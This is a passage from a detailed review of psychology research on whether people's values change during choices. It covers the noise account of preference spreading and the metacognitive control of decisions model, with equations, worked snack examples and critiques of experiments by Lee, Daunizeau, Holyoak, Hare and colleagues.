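The noise account also predicts that spreading falls with value certainty, if ratings contain more error when people are less certain of them. *An Empirical Test of the Role of Value Certainty in Decision Making* supports that assumption. In one experiment, 37 students rated 200 snacks three times, and their ratings varied more for the snacks they were less sure about (median correlation −0.25). In a second experiment, with 50 people, spreading fell with value certainty, but only slightly (−0.045, p = 0.048). Everyone in that experiment made their choices after the first rating and before the second, so there was no control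 group to show how much of the relationship came from error.

Lee and Daunizeau accept that some of the change may happen after the choice, but think researchers have overestimated how much. They point out that Sharot and colleagues found average spreading of only 0.07 after blind choices, compared with 0.38 after ordinary ones in another experiment. But people have less to regret after choosing between options they could not see, so this comparison may underestimate the role of dissonance.

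### Why slower choices show less spreading

Lee and Daunizeau found that slower choices went with less spreading, with an average correlation of −0.12, even after they controlled for the first ratings and value certainty. If thinking changes values, one might instead expect people who think for longer to change them more.

One of their two replies is that response time may be a poor measure of how much thinking people do. A person can think hard for two seconds or idly for five. If people think more intensely when they decide quickly, fast choices could involve more re-evaluation.

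The other reply concerns when people stop deliberating. Suppose the woman chooses once one snack is far enough ahead, and the lead she requires shrinks over time. If the orange quickly pulls ahead, she chooses early, with high confidence and a lot of spreading. If the two snacks stay level, she deliberates until a tiny lead is enough, then chooses with low confidence and little spreading. Lee and Daunizeau simulated this with a drift-diffusion model whose bounds move closer together over time, and it produced the negative correlation. They say fixed bounds should produce no systematic relationship.

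Both replies are reasonable, but if re-evaluation can accompany either slow or fast choices, response time provides little evidence for it. Lee and Daunizeau themselves say that the correlation is not clear direct evidence of changes during the decision. Lee and Pezzulo's simulation with fixed values, described earlier, also produced more spreading in faster choices.

### Ratings made during the choice

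Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, asked people how much they liked snacks while they were choosing between them. The 178 online participants rated 100 snacks on a 100-point scale, chose one snack from each of 50 pairs, and then rated the snacks again. One group chose by clicking on a snack, as usual. Another moved a slider under each snack to show how much they liked it, and the snack with the higher rating counted as their choice. A third group set both sliders and then clicked on the snack they preferred.

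| How people chose | People | Spreading by the time of the choice | Spreading by the final rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 60 | – | 2.1 |
| Sliders, then click | 58 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| Sliders only | 60 | 6.5 | 2.2 |

The ratings had therefore already spread apart before people reported a choice. As with the job offers, everyone saw the same pairs, so if values were fixed and errors were independent, the ratings should not spread apart on average across all the pairs.

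Changes of mind were also more common than choices that contradicted only the later ratings (9% versus 6% among people who simply clicked). This suggests that people's values really changed, unless they had become better at rating by the second session.

But using the sliders may have created some of the early spreading. In the group that used only sliders, a slip that put the orange slightly above the chocolate also made the orange the "chosen" snack, so errors tended to favour the chosen snack. People may also have exaggerated the difference to make sure the computer recorded their intended choice. Lee and Holyoak acknowledge this possibility, but note that the group that clicked afterwards had no need to exaggerate. That group still showed spreading of 4.0 points.

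A harder problem is that people may have silently made up their minds and then set the sliders to match. The change would then have come before the click but after the decision, when dissonance theory predicts it. Lee and Holyoak suggest tracking whether people look at the sliders throughout the decision or only at the end. They also doubt that the distinction matters, since ratings and choices probably draw on the same process of evaluation. But it matters for the dispute about timing, because the change helps people decide in only one of the two explanations.

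The final spreading was almost identical in all three groups, so the sliders don't seem to have affected the lasting change. They may still have affected the temporary change, which Lee and Holyoak could not measure in the group that only clicked. The sliders did affect people's confidence in their choices, which averaged 74% with clicks, 77% with sliders and clicks, and 83% with sliders alone. Another group that rated the same pairs side by side, without choosing, would have helped show how much spreading comes from the comparison itself.

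People who showed more spreading on a choice also made it faster and with more confidence, possibly because the change made the choice easier. But additional spreading between the choice and the final rating was also associated with faster, more confident choices, and this later spreading can't have sped up choices that people had already made. Lee and Holyoak suggest that the later changes may correct exaggerated ratings. The first ratings may also have failed to capture a real difference in liking that made the choice easy and then appeared in both sets of later ratings.

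The early spreading soon fell from 4.0 to 2.1 points in one group and from 6.5 to 2.2 in the other. Lee and Holyoak interpret this to mean that people magnify the difference between options while deciding, and that part of the change remains because they have learned something about what they like.

They also found that pairs with more spreading during the choice tended to lose more of it afterwards, with correlations of −0.50 and −0.43. But noise alone could produce this pattern. Suppose that the true gap between two snacks never changes, and call the errors in the three measurements of it e1, e2 and e3. The change up to the choice is e2 − e1, and the change afterwards is e3 − e2. A large e2 raises the first difference and lowers the second. If the errors are independent and all have variance σ², the covariance of the two changes is −σ² and each has a variance of 2σ², so their correlation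 is

−σ²/2σ² = −0.5.

The fall in average spreading is therefore better evidence of fading than the correlations are, though exaggerated slider ratings could explain some of the fall.

Simon et al. (2008) had already asked whether constructed preferences last, since lasting ones could constrain many later decisions. According to Lee and Holyoak, shifts in attribute ratings in that research could fade within 15 minutes when people did other tasks in between. If values change back this quickly, ratings at the end of an experiment may only partly reflect what people valued when they chose.

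## The metacognitive control model, 2021

*Trading mental effort for confidence in the metacognitive control of value-based decision-making* (Lee and Daunizeau, 2021) proposed an explanation for how much values change during a decision and when deliberation stops. *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, published two years later, measured the change but explained neither. In the 2021 model, called the metacognitive control of decisions (MCD), thinking makes a person more confident in her choice but takes effort, so she thinks only as much as the expected gain in confidence justifies. She sets that amount before she starts, whereas in a later version, presented in *The online metacognitive control of decisions* (Bénon, Lee and colleagues, 2024), she can revise it as she deliberates.

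### Uncertain values

The model represents the woman's first estimate of each snack as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and variance σ (a symbol statisticians usually use for the standard deviation). One can think of the distribution as her prediction of how much she will enjoy the snack. If ratings run from 0 to 1, a variance of 0.02 is a standard deviation of about 0.14, or 14 points on the 100-point scale.

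She takes the snack with the higher mean, and her confidence is the probability that it really is the better one for her. The difference between two independent Gaussian values is also Gaussian, with a mean equal to the gap between their means and a variance equal to the sum of their variances. So

confidence = Φ(gap / √(σA + σB)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x. Lee and Daunizeau replace Φ with the logistic curve s(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which is easier to work with. A standard logistic variable has a variance of π²/3, so multiplying by π/√3 puts the two curves on the same scale. If both snacks are equally uncertain, this becomes

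confidence ≈ s(π × gap / √(6σ)).

### What thinking does to the estimates

Let z be the total mental effort, such as attention and memory search, that the woman puts into the choice. The model does not specify what the effort consists of, and it assumes that she divides it equally between the two snacks.

Effort makes each estimate more precise. Precision is 1 divided by the variance, and it grows in a straight line:

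1/σ(z) = 1/σ0 + βz.

Here σ0 is the variance before deliberation, and β is the precision that each unit of effort adds. Using Bayes' rule to combine a Gaussian belief with Gaussian evidence of precision βz gives the same final variance as the model.

Effort also shifts each mean by a random amount δ:

μ(z) = μ0 + δ, where δ has mean 0 and variance γz.

The mean of δ is zero because, if she could predict that thinking would raise her estimate of the orange's value, she should raise it now. But she can predict that thinking longer will bring up more considerations and so tend to move her estimates further. The parameter γ sets how much further.

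### Why an unpredictable shift can raise confidence

Suppose the chocolate leads by 5 points, and thinking will move the gap by 10 points in either direction with equal probability. The chocolate will end up 15 points ahead or the orange 5 points ahead. She takes whichever snack is ahead, so its average lead is 10 points, twice the original gap. If the chocolate had led by 30 points, the new lead would be 40 or 20, and the average would still be 30. On average, thinking should therefore widen a small gap but hardly affect a large one.

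In the model, both means move, so the shift in the gap has a variance of 2γz. Write Δ for the initial gap and Q for the probability that the order reverses. The expected size of the new gap, ignoring its sign, is

E = 2√(γz/π) × exp(−Δ²/(4γz)) + Δ(1 − 2Q),

and the variance of its size is V = 2γz + Δ² − E².

To get the expected confidence, we have to average the confidence formula over all the gaps she might end up with. If we treat the size of the new gap as roughly Gaussian, its variance V simply joins the uncertainty that remains about the two snacks, which is 2σ(z):

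expected confidence ≈ s(πE / √(6σ(z) + 3V)).

More effort lowers σ(z) and raises E, both of which increase confidence. But it also raises V, which reduces it.

### How much thinking is worth it

Effort costs α per unit, and R is how much the person cares about being confident in this decision. She picks the z that maximises

R × expected confidence − αz.

No formula gives the best z directly, but a computer can find it by trying different values.

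Lee and Daunizeau took this trade-off from the theory of the expected value of control, in which people exert mental control when the benefit outweighs the effort. According to *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, that theory aims to explain whether, where and how much control people apply, and assumes that they use it to get outcomes their habits would not produce. MCD also weighs benefit against effort, but the benefit is confidence.

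This example uses σ0 = 0.02, β = 50, γ = 0.01, R = 1 and α = 0.18, which are chosen to make the arithmetic clear and do not come from data. The woman rates the snacks 70 and 65 in the close pair, so Δ = 0.05, and 70 and 40 in the distant pair, so Δ = 0.3.

| Effort z | Close pair: confidence | Close pair: confidence minus cost | Distant pair: confidence | Distant pair: confidence minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
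| 0 | 0.61 | 0.611 | 0.94 | 0.938 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.625 | 0.94 | 0.899 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.631 | 0.94 | 0.852 |
| 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.625 | 0.94 | 0.804 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.610 | 0.94 | 0.757 |

For the close pair, the best effort is about 0.5, which raises her expected confidence from 0.61 to 0.72. For the distant pair, her confidence is already 0.94 and thinking would add almost nothing, so she should choose at once.

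Most of the gain for the close pair comes from the shifts. If effort only made her estimates more precise (γ = 0), the same effort would raise her confidence to just 0.64. A very small effort isn't worthwhile. At z = 0.05, her confidence minus the cost is 0.608, slightly lower than with no effort, because such small shifts rarely change the order of the two options.

In this example, the best effort leaves her only 0.02 better off than choosing immediately, a difference small enough for the approximations to matter. If we average the Gaussian confidence exactly, it starts at 0.60, and the best effort is about 0.4, which raises confidence to 0.67. The pattern is the same, but the second decimal place isn't reliable.

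### Changes of mind and spreading

Suppose the chocolate starts Δ ahead, and let D be the change in its lead. The order reverses if D is below −Δ. Since D has mean 0 and variance 2γz, the probability of a change of mind is

Q = Φ(−Δ/√(2γz)) ≈ s(−πΔ/√(6γz)).

For the close pair at z = 0.5, this gives about 0.29.

The same shift determines the expected spreading. If D is above −Δ, she takes the chocolate, and the spreading is D, which may be negative. If D is below −Δ, she takes the orange. Its value has gone from Δ below the chocolate's to −D − Δ above it, so the spreading is −D, which is positive.

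Now average over all values of D. Between −Δ and Δ, every positive value has an equally likely negative one that cancels it. What remains is the two tails, where D is larger than Δ in either direction, and both count as positive spreading. The expected spreading is therefore twice the integral of x × p(x) from Δ to infinity, where p is the density of D. For a Gaussian with mean 0, that integral equals the variance times p(Δ), so

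expected spreading = 2 × 2γz × p(Δ) = 2√(γz/π) × exp(−Δ²/(4γz)).

This is also the first term of E. For the close pair it is about 0.07, or 7 points on the 100-point scale. If γ = 0, the means never move, so there are no changes of mind or spreading, however precise the estimates become.

These formulas make the re-evaluation account similar to the noise account. Q is exactly what Thurstone's rule gives for someone who has fixed values but judges each one with a Gaussian error of variance γz. In MCD, however, the shift in values lasts until the second ratings and tends to be larger the harder the person thought.

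Even the later ratings are ambiguous. When two snacks start out equal, the formula gives a spreading of 0.80 standard deviations of D. The calculation of Chen and Risen's artefact used the same factor, with D as the true gap hidden by errors in the first ratings.

### Six predictions from one quantity

To apply the model, Lee and Daunizeau treat a person's first ratings as the initial means and her certainty ratings as a measure of how precise they are. The best z then determines everything else:

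| Measurement | What it corresponds to in the model | When ratings are closer or less certain |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | Effort z, if people think with steady intensity | Longer |
| Reported effort | Effort z | Higher |
| Choice confidence | Expected confidence at the best z | Lower |
| Changes of mind | Q | More frequent |
| Spreading of alternatives | 2√(γz/π) × exp(−Δ²/(4γz)) | Larger |
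| Certainty gain | βz | Larger |

In the illustration, greater certainty reduces the best effort. If the variance of each estimate in the close pair were 0.01 instead of 0.02, the best effort would fall from about 0.5 to 0.4, and the woman would finish with a confidence of about 0.75.

The prediction for confidence depends on how effective effort is. Thinking raises confidence most where it was lowest, so if effort were effective enough, a hard choice could end with as much confidence as an easy one. Lee and Daunizeau assume that effort is only moderately effective and makes up for only part of the difficulty. In the illustration, confidence therefore ends at 0.72 for the close pair and 0.94 for the distant pair.

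The model also predicts more effort when a decision matters more (higher R) and less when thinking carries a larger penalty (higher α). It does not explain what makes a decision important. Lee and Daunizeau suggest that importance might depend on how long the person has to live with the choice or how much else it affects, but they do not settle the question.

Fixed values can also explain several of these patterns. But in MCD, all six measurements depend on the same z, so researchers can estimate the model from some of them and predict the others.

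### When the closest pairs get less thought

Effort doesn't always rise as the gap shrinks. That depends on whether thinking mainly makes estimates more precise or mainly moves them. This table shows how one unit of effort changes expected confidence in each extreme case, again with σ0 = 0.02:

| Initial gap Δ | Only precision improves (β = 50, γ = 0) | Only the means shift (β = 0, γ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
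| 0 | 0 | +0.22 |
| 0.05 | +0.04 | +0.12 |
| 0.1 | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| 0.2 | +0.07 | −0.02 |
| 0.3 | +0.04 | −0.04 |

If thinking only makes the estimates more precise, two estimates that start equal stay equal. The person's confidence remains at 0.5, so she may as well pick at random. When the gap between the estimates is large, she is already nearly certain. Thinking therefore helps most at intermediate gaps, and effort rises and then falls as the gap grows. If thinking only moves the means of the estimates, it helps most when they are closest, and effort falls steadily as the gap grows.

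This makes the model harder to refute, because a large β would fit people thinking less about the closest pairs and a large γ would fit them thinking more. But the two cases differ in other ways, since someone with a γ close to zero should almost never change her mind and should show almost no spreading.

### Is confidence the right thing to pay for?

In the left-hand column of that table, where γ = 0, thinking can't change which snack the woman takes. It still raises her confidence, so under the model she should think if doing so takes little enough effort. Lee and Daunizeau write that there should be no incentive to deliberate when deliberation can't change the preference, but their model has that property only if β is also zero or thinking takes too much effort.

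The puzzle arises because the model rewards her for feeling sure. It could instead reward her for getting a better snack. The higher of two means equals half their sum plus half the gap between them. She does not expect thinking to change the sum, so the expected improvement is half the expected increase in the gap, or (E − Δ)/2. This is zero when γ = 0, as it should be. For the close pair at z = 0.5, it is (0.092 − 0.05)/2, or about 2 points on the 100-point scale.

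Bénon and colleagues point out that this alternative ignores β. They defend confidence as a simplification that works for any kind of decision, including judgements with a correct answer, because the process that ends deliberation can work without information about how the rest of the mind compares the options. This is a reasonable argument for a general-purpose mechanism, but it doesn't show that people care about confidence for its own sake when they pick a snack.

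One might also object that close pairs deserve the least effort, because it hardly matters which of two about equally good snacks you take. Lee and Daunizeau reply that foods with similar overall values can still differ in taste and healthiness, so choosing between them commits a person to caring more about one attribute than the other. A simpler reply, as in Chen and Risen's argument, is that equal estimates don't imply equal values. With σ0 = 0.02, two snacks with the same estimate differ in true value by about 16 points on average, so it is worth some thought to find out which is better.

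### Do the shifts match what the person learns?

The model treats β and γ as separate, but for someone who reasons consistently they are linked. Her uncertainty now about how much she will enjoy the orange has to equal the uncertainty she expects to be left with, plus the variance of where her estimate will end up. Statisticians call this the law of total variance. Here it means that

σ0 = σ(z) + γz, or γz = σ0 − σ(z).

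If she expects to learn a lot, she should expect her estimate to move a lot. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) show more generally, in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, that the expected movement in a Bayesian's expectations, measured as the sum of squared changes, equals the expected reduction in variance.

In one of their examples, someone about to see two fair coins tossed puts the chance of two heads at 1/4. The variance of that belief is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the belief drops to 0, a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, the belief rises to 1/2 and then goes to 0 or 1, a total movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The average of 1/16 and 5/16 is 3/16, which equals the initial variance.

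In the snack illustration, an effort of z = 0.5 reduces the variance from 0.0200 to 0.0133, a fall of 0.0067. The variance of the shift is 0.0050, slightly less than a coherent person would expect. At z = 1, the fall and the shift variance are both 0.01. At z = 2, the shift variance is 0.02, equal to the entire initial variance, even though a third of that variance remains.

No constant values of β and γ can make the variance removed equal the variance of the shift at more than one positive amount of effort, z. The variance removed is βσ0²z/(1 + βσ0z), which levels off at σ0, while the variance of the shift grows linearly with z.

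Bénon and colleagues work through two ways of thinking that show the same conflict from either side. In one, a person averages noisy signals about a snack's hidden value. Precision then grows in a straight line, as the model assumes, but later signals move the estimate less and less, so a constant γ is only an approximation. In the other, she considers attributes one at a time, such as taste and then healthiness. There the variance of the shift does grow in a straight line, and it is precision that doesn't. (Lee and Daunizeau had also tried a version in which the shift variance levels off, and found that it explained their data no better.)

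The mismatch undermines one of the model's stated properties. A coherent person can never expect thinking to lower her confidence on average. If p is the probability she gives to the orange being better, she can't expect p to rise or fall on average, because she would then change it now. Her confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p, so its expected value after thinking can't be below its present value.

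When the shifts are larger than the learning justifies, the argument about p no longer holds, and expected confidence can fall with effort. This contradicts Lee and Daunizeau's claim, repeated by Bénon and colleagues, that it always rises as long as β or γ is above zero. In the last row of the table of extreme cases, expected confidence drops from 0.94 to 0.90. New considerations shift the woman's estimates without making her any less uncertain, so on average they can only make a clear favourite less clear.

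This mismatch has a limited effect because a person in the model can always choose z = 0, so she never exerts effort that she expects to lower her confidence. It still changes the optimal amount of effort in the model, and it means that an estimate of β or γ may not reflect how much a person learned.

Another possible defense of the free parameters is that real people aren't coherent. Augenblick and Rabin examined predictions of geopolitical events by more than three thousand forecasters and found that the predictions moved about 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. A large γ might capture this overreaction. But γ sets both how far the woman's estimates will move and how far she expects them to move, and people who overreact don't usually expect to.

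The coherence condition also affects what it means to say that a value has changed. It applies only if the woman's estimate can be right or wrong about something, such as how much she will enjoy eating the orange. In the version with noisy signals, that hidden value stays fixed while she learns about it, even as her estimates shift, her choice contradicts her first ratings and the ratings spread apart. Someone who believes that tastes are stable could therefore accept the model, but they would have to give up two ideas: that the first ratings measured those tastes well, and that a choice contradicting those ratings must be a mistake.

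## Tests of the model and its revision, 2021–2025

In *Trading mental effort for confidence in the metacognitive control of value-based decision-making*, Lee and Daunizeau tested the model's six predictions on the 41 people in Paris who rated 148 foods (50 fruits, 50 vegetables and 48 snacks) before and after choosing between them. Each person made 74 choices and, after each one, reported their confidence and how much they had thought about it.

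Sixty of the choices were hypothetical. In another seven, participants knew they would have to eat the food they chose. In the remaining seven, they lost €0.20 from a €5 bonus for every second they took to decide. They kept about €4 on average, so they spent only about five seconds in total on those seven choices.

For each person, Lee and Daunizeau estimated how every measurement varied with the gap between the two first ratings and with the person's average certainty about them. This table gives the average effects, in standard deviations of the measurement for each standard deviation of the gap or of certainty:

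| Measurement | Larger gap | Greater certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | −0.16 | −0.08 |
| Reported effort | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Choice confidence | +0.25 | +0.16 |
| Changes of mind | −0.17 | −0.08 |
| Spreading of alternatives | −0.09 | −0.04 |
| Certainty gain | −0.01 | −0.61 |

Eleven of the twelve effects were statistically significant and in the direction the model predicts. The exception was the effect of the gap on certainty gain. But most of the effects were small. If the gap and certainty are unrelated, together they account for about 0.16² + 0.08², or 3%, of the variation in response time. The same calculation gives 9% for confidence and 1% for spreading.

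Technical problems reduced the sample for comparing the three kinds of choice to 30 people. As the model predicts, they took longer and reported more effort when choosing foods they would have to eat. When time cost money, they chose much faster (−0.26) but did not report less effort (p = 0.66). Lee and Daunizeau suggest that people thought harder for a shorter time, which is similar to their 2020 explanation of why slower choices showed less spreading. That may be true, but the model did not predict this result, because it has only one quantity of effort and no rule for dividing it between time and intensity.

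The effort ratings seem to reflect something that happened during the choice. People's pupils were wider during choices they later rated as more effortful, and this relationship was significant from half a second after the pair appeared.

### Predicting one set of measurements from another

The journal published the three reviewers' reports on the first version of the paper. One reviewer was not impressed that the model matched people's behaviour, because Lee and Daunizeau had fitted it to all of that behaviour at once. The reviewer suggested fitting it to some measurements and using it to predict the others.

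Lee and Daunizeau tested whether the model could predict some measures after being fitted to others. They estimated each person's parameters from confidence, spreading, changes of mind and certainty gain, and used them to predict how that person's response times and reported effort would vary from choice to choice. Then they estimated the parameters from response time and effort, and used them to predict the other four measures. All six predictions were better than chance (p < 0.001). The typical correlation between the model's predictions and the data was about 0.2.

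Chance is a low bar here, though. Suppose we ignore the model and assume only that people take longer over choices they feel less sure about. Confidence rises by 0.25 with the gap and by 0.16 with certainty, so we can score how easy each choice is as 0.25 × gap + 0.16 × certainty. If the gap and certainty are unrelated, the correlation between this score and response time is

(0.25 × −0.16 + 0.16 × −0.08)/√(0.25² + 0.16²) = −0.18.

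The best possible weighting of the gap and certainty gives √(0.16² + 0.08²), which is also 0.18. A score that uses only the confidence data therefore predicts response time about as well as any linear score could. The out-of-sample test is good evidence that the measurements share a dimension of difficulty, which the noise account would also predict, but it is much weaker evidence that people trade effort for confidence.

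The reviewers also asked whether the fitting procedure could recover the model's parameters. Lee and Daunizeau simulated 1,000 sets of 100 choices with known parameters and realistic noise, and estimated the parameters from the simulated data. The true value of β, which sets how much effort sharpens an estimate, accounted for only 0.3% of the variation in its estimates. For the other four parameters, the figure ranged from 5.3% to 22.7%. Without the noise, it was above 95% for all five, so less noisy data would improve the estimates.

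If the predictions succeeded even though the parameters were this hard to estimate, the predictions probably didn't depend much on any one person's parameters. A stricter test would compare them with predictions made using another person's parameters.

Another request was to compare the model with two simpler ones, in which effort either only sharpens the estimates or only shifts them. Lee and Daunizeau thought this unwise because the parameters were so hard to recover. They argued instead that effort must shift the estimates, because the ratings spread apart by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and must also sharpen them, because average certainty rose (p = 0.027, one-tailed).

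Neither result settles whether reversals are noise or re-evaluation. Chen and Risen showed that spreading also occurs when values are fixed and ratings are noisy. People may feel surer about their second ratings simply because they have seen the foods before. In Lee and Daunizeau's 2020 experiment, certainty did not rise significantly more in people who rated, chose and rated again than in people who rated twice before choosing.

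Ordinary linear regressions on the gap, certainty and type of choice described the data better than the model did. Even when Lee and Daunizeau fitted the model to one measurement at a time, it captured only about 81% of the variation that the regressions explained. It did significantly worse for response time, reported effort and certainty gain. They answer that the constraints that make the model fit less well also allow it to predict one measurement from another. This is a fair defence of having a theory, but the simple score for easiness makes such predictions too.

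### How much could be noise

The largest effect in the experiment, −0.61 for certainty on certainty gain, is the least informative. Low certainty ratings, like low value ratings, tend to rise the second time even if the underlying certainty or value hasn't changed. If true certainty is constant and the two reports are equally noisy, the correlation between the first report and the change is −√((1 − r)/2), where r is the test–retest reliability. For certainty ratings r was 0.37, which gives −0.56. Lee and Daunizeau acknowledge that this tendency probably inflates the effect, but the calculation suggests that it could account for nearly all of it.

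The errors, choices that contradict both sets of ratings, are a bigger problem. They made up about 12% of choices, nearly as many as changes of mind. In the model, a person always chooses the food she values more at the end of her deliberation, and her later ratings report those values, so she should never make such an error. Lee and Daunizeau attribute the errors to lapses of attention or slips of the hand. But a person choosing at random would pick the preferred food half the time, so about a quarter of all choices would have to be lapses to produce that many errors, which seems far too many for a task with no time limit.

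More likely, many of the errors come from noise in the later ratings. If so, the first ratings are presumably just as noisy, and that noise must produce some of the apparent changes of mind.

Lee and Daunizeau's 2020 experiment had a control group that chose after both ratings, but this one did not. They give two reasons for doubting that the artefact explains their results on spreading. The first is that response time and reported effort predicted how much spreading each choice showed. But effort and the artefact are both greatest for close pairs, so effort would also predict artificial spreading. The second reason is better, because in 2020 the link between the gap and spreading was stronger among people who made their choices between the first and second ratings than in the control group.

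### Re-checking confidence during the choice

In the 2021 model, a person decides in advance how much effort to spend on a choice, so two pairs of options with the same ratings and the same certainty should take her equally long. Even if she realises partway through which option she wants, she continues until she has used up the planned effort. In the online version by Bénon and colleagues, she checks her confidence as she deliberates and stops when more thought is no longer worth the effort.

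This is an optimal stopping problem, so it can be solved by working backwards from the end. Suppose she deliberates in steps and has to choose after the last one. At each earlier step, she can take the snack that is ahead or deliberate for another step. Keeping the settings of the earlier snack illustration, suppose each step takes 0.25 units of effort, which carries a penalty of 0.045, and she runs out of time at one full unit.

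With one step left, she compares her present confidence with the confidence she can expect after that step:

| Lead of the snack in front | Confidence now | Expected confidence after the last step | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.148 |
| 5 points | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.048 |
| 10 points | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.004 |

She should keep thinking if the gain is more than 0.045, so she stops once the lead exceeds about 5 points. One step earlier, thinking is worth slightly more, because if the next step leaves the snacks level, she can still take the last one. She should therefore stop at that point only if the lead exceeds about 7 points. The same reasoning gives the rule for every earlier step, assuming she makes the best decision at all later ones.

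She can use her confidence instead of keeping track of the leads, since each lead corresponds to a level of confidence. In this example, she stops halfway through if her confidence has reached about 0.66, and with one step left if it has reached about 0.63. At the end she has to choose however confident she is, so the threshold is 0.50.

In Bénon and colleagues' simulations, the threshold was higher when effort was more effective and lower when it was more costly, but neither factor had much effect on how the threshold changed over time. That depended mainly on how the cost of effort built up. The threshold fell from the start when each additional moment of thought added more cost than the one before, but it could rise before falling when the cost built up more evenly.

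The online version did slightly better than the 2021 version in these simulations. On average it used less effort and reached higher confidence, because it could stop early when new considerations happened to favour one option strongly. This advantage grew with γ, which sets how far thinking moves the estimates.

### Why slower choices can be less confident

In the online version, the woman's confidence when she chooses roughly equals the threshold at that moment. If the threshold falls over time, her slower choices will be less confident, even among pairs with identical ratings. This negative link appears only across choices, because the longest ones are those in which neither snack's estimated value rose clearly above the other's. While she thinks about any one pair, her confidence still tends to rise. The 2021 version has no such link between time and confidence among pairs with identical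 ratings, because it gives them all the same effort.

Bénon and colleagues reanalyzed the data from the 41 people in the 2021 study, without preregistering their analyses, and found the patterns they had simulated. Confident choices were faster and agreed with the ratings more often. Confidence rose with the gap between the ratings when people chose the food they had rated higher (average correlation 0.27) and fell with the gap when they chose the food they had rated lower (−0.18).

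These patterns don't show that values change during a choice, because they all appear in the simulations of someone learning about fixed hidden values from noisy signals. Researchers have also found the reversed link between gap and confidence in perceptual judgements, which have a correct answer.

The re-analysis also uses the ratings differently. In 2021, they represented rough first estimates that deliberation then revises. In the 2024 simulations, both options start from the same estimate, and deliberation moves the estimates towards the options' hidden values. When Bénon and colleagues analyse the real data, they use the ratings in place of those hidden values, which is hard to reconcile with treating them as first estimates.

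The data also do not show that people seek confidence. When a reviewer questioned this assumption, Lee and Daunizeau replied that people spend the most time and effort on close pairs. But someone who only wanted a better snack would do this too, since thinking about a close pair is more likely to change her choice.

Bénon and colleagues simulated such a person by replacing confidence with the value of the chosen option. Across 200 random parameter settings, the two versions behaved very similarly, although deliberation lasted longer on average in the value version. They present this as a sign that the model is robust. It also means that we can hardly use choices, response times and confidence ratings from an experiment like this one to determine whether people seek confidence or value.

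### Certainty about pleasure and nutrition

In *Value certainty and choice confidence are multidimensional constructs that guide decision-making*, Lee and Hare measured how sure people were of a snack's separate attributes as well as of its overall value. Online, 107 people rated 100 snacks for overall value, pleasure and nutrition, said how sure they were of each rating, and made hypothetical choices between the snacks in 50 pairs.

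A snack's overall value depended much more on pleasure (0.78) than on nutrition (0.14). Certainty about overall value also depended more on certainty about pleasure (0.30) than on certainty about nutrition (0.12). People were more confident in a choice when they were surer about either attribute of the two snacks. But certainty about the attributes had no significant effect on response time, and a second experiment with 93 people also found little sign of an effect.

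In the model, certainty raises confidence directly, because two precise estimates are easier to tell apart. Almost any theory of confidence would predict this. This model's distinctive claim is that certainty saves effort, and response time tests that claim better than confidence does. The results on overall value were more favorable to the model, since Lee and Hare report that they mostly replicated the earlier findings.

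In the second experiment, people rated 60 snacks before and after choosing between them in 30 pairs. As in Lee and Holyoak's experiment, everyone saw the same pairs, which makes the artefact less of a concern. The ratings spread apart by 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or 1 point on a 100-point scale (p = 0.023). This is evidence of a real but very small change, and Lee and Hare had picked pairs that produced the most spreading in earlier research.

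Lee and Hare also conclude that people became more certain about both the chosen and the rejected snacks. Their evidence is a positive intercept when they predict later certainty from earlier certainty. This intercept is the expected later certainty for a snack that someone was completely unsure about at first. Noise in the ratings is enough to make it positive, even if average certainty stays the same.

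Certainty rose 0.01 to 0.03 more for chosen snacks than for rejected ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing may have caused this difference. But if people are surer about snacks they like, the chosen snacks may have had a small advantage from the start, and correcting for noisy first ratings would remove only part of it.

### Choices among three snacks

In *Decision makers consider all options in choice triplets*, Lee (2025) tested whether the same patterns hold when people have three options. The data came from 46 people tested in Paris in 2019, before the model's publication. They rated 300 snacks, made 100 choices among three snacks at a time, and rated the snacks again. Lee measured spreading by comparing the change in the chosen snack's rating with the average change for the two rejected ones.

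This table compares choices in which the relevant gap was below 11 points with choices in which it was between 22 and 33 points:

| Measurement | Gap between best and second: small, large | Gap between second and worst: small, large |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the highest-rated snack | 54%, 84% | 61%, 74% |
| Choice confidence | 62%, 74% | 63%, 74% |
| Response time | 3.1 s, 2.2 s | 3.0 s, 2.3 s |
| Reported effort | 39%, 29% | 37%, 31% |
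| Spreading | 8 points, 3 points | 7 points, 4 points |

For some measurements, the second gap mattered almost as much as the first, so people don't seem to have discarded the worst snack straight away. The direction of all these effects fits the model but, as with pairs, it also fits a simple notion of difficulty, and the effect on spreading could also come from the artefact.

The results for certainty were mixed. When people were surer of the three snacks, they were more confident in their choice (p = 0.047) and their ratings spread less (p < 0.001). They also tended to choose faster, but this was not significant (p = 0.065). Certainty had no detectable effect on reported effort or on how often people chose the snack they had rated highest. (In the paper's discussion, Lee describes two of these results the other way round, as if certainty had affected response time but not confidence. The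 regression results show the opposite.)

The failed prediction about reported effort is more serious, because in the model certainty works by reducing the need for effort. With 46 people and noisy certainty ratings, the study could easily have missed a small effect. Lee suggests that certainty may matter less when there are more than two options.

Lee also found an effect that the model doesn't predict. When people liked all three snacks more, they chose faster and more confidently, and reported less effort, even when the gaps and certainty were the same. Lee and Hare had found that people chose faster and more confidently between more pleasurable snacks, and Lee and Daunizeau mention that people in the 2021 experiment spent more time and effort choosing between two foods they disliked. In the model, only the gap and certainty should matter unless the decision becomes more important. One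 could assume that people care more about avoiding a bad snack than about getting the best of several good ones, but the model doesn't explain why they would.

On average, the chosen snack's rating rose by 4 points, the better rejected snack's fell by 4, and the worst snack's didn't change. But the worst snack's rating rose more, or fell less, when the best snack had a higher rating. Lee takes this as a sign that people re-evaluated all three snacks.

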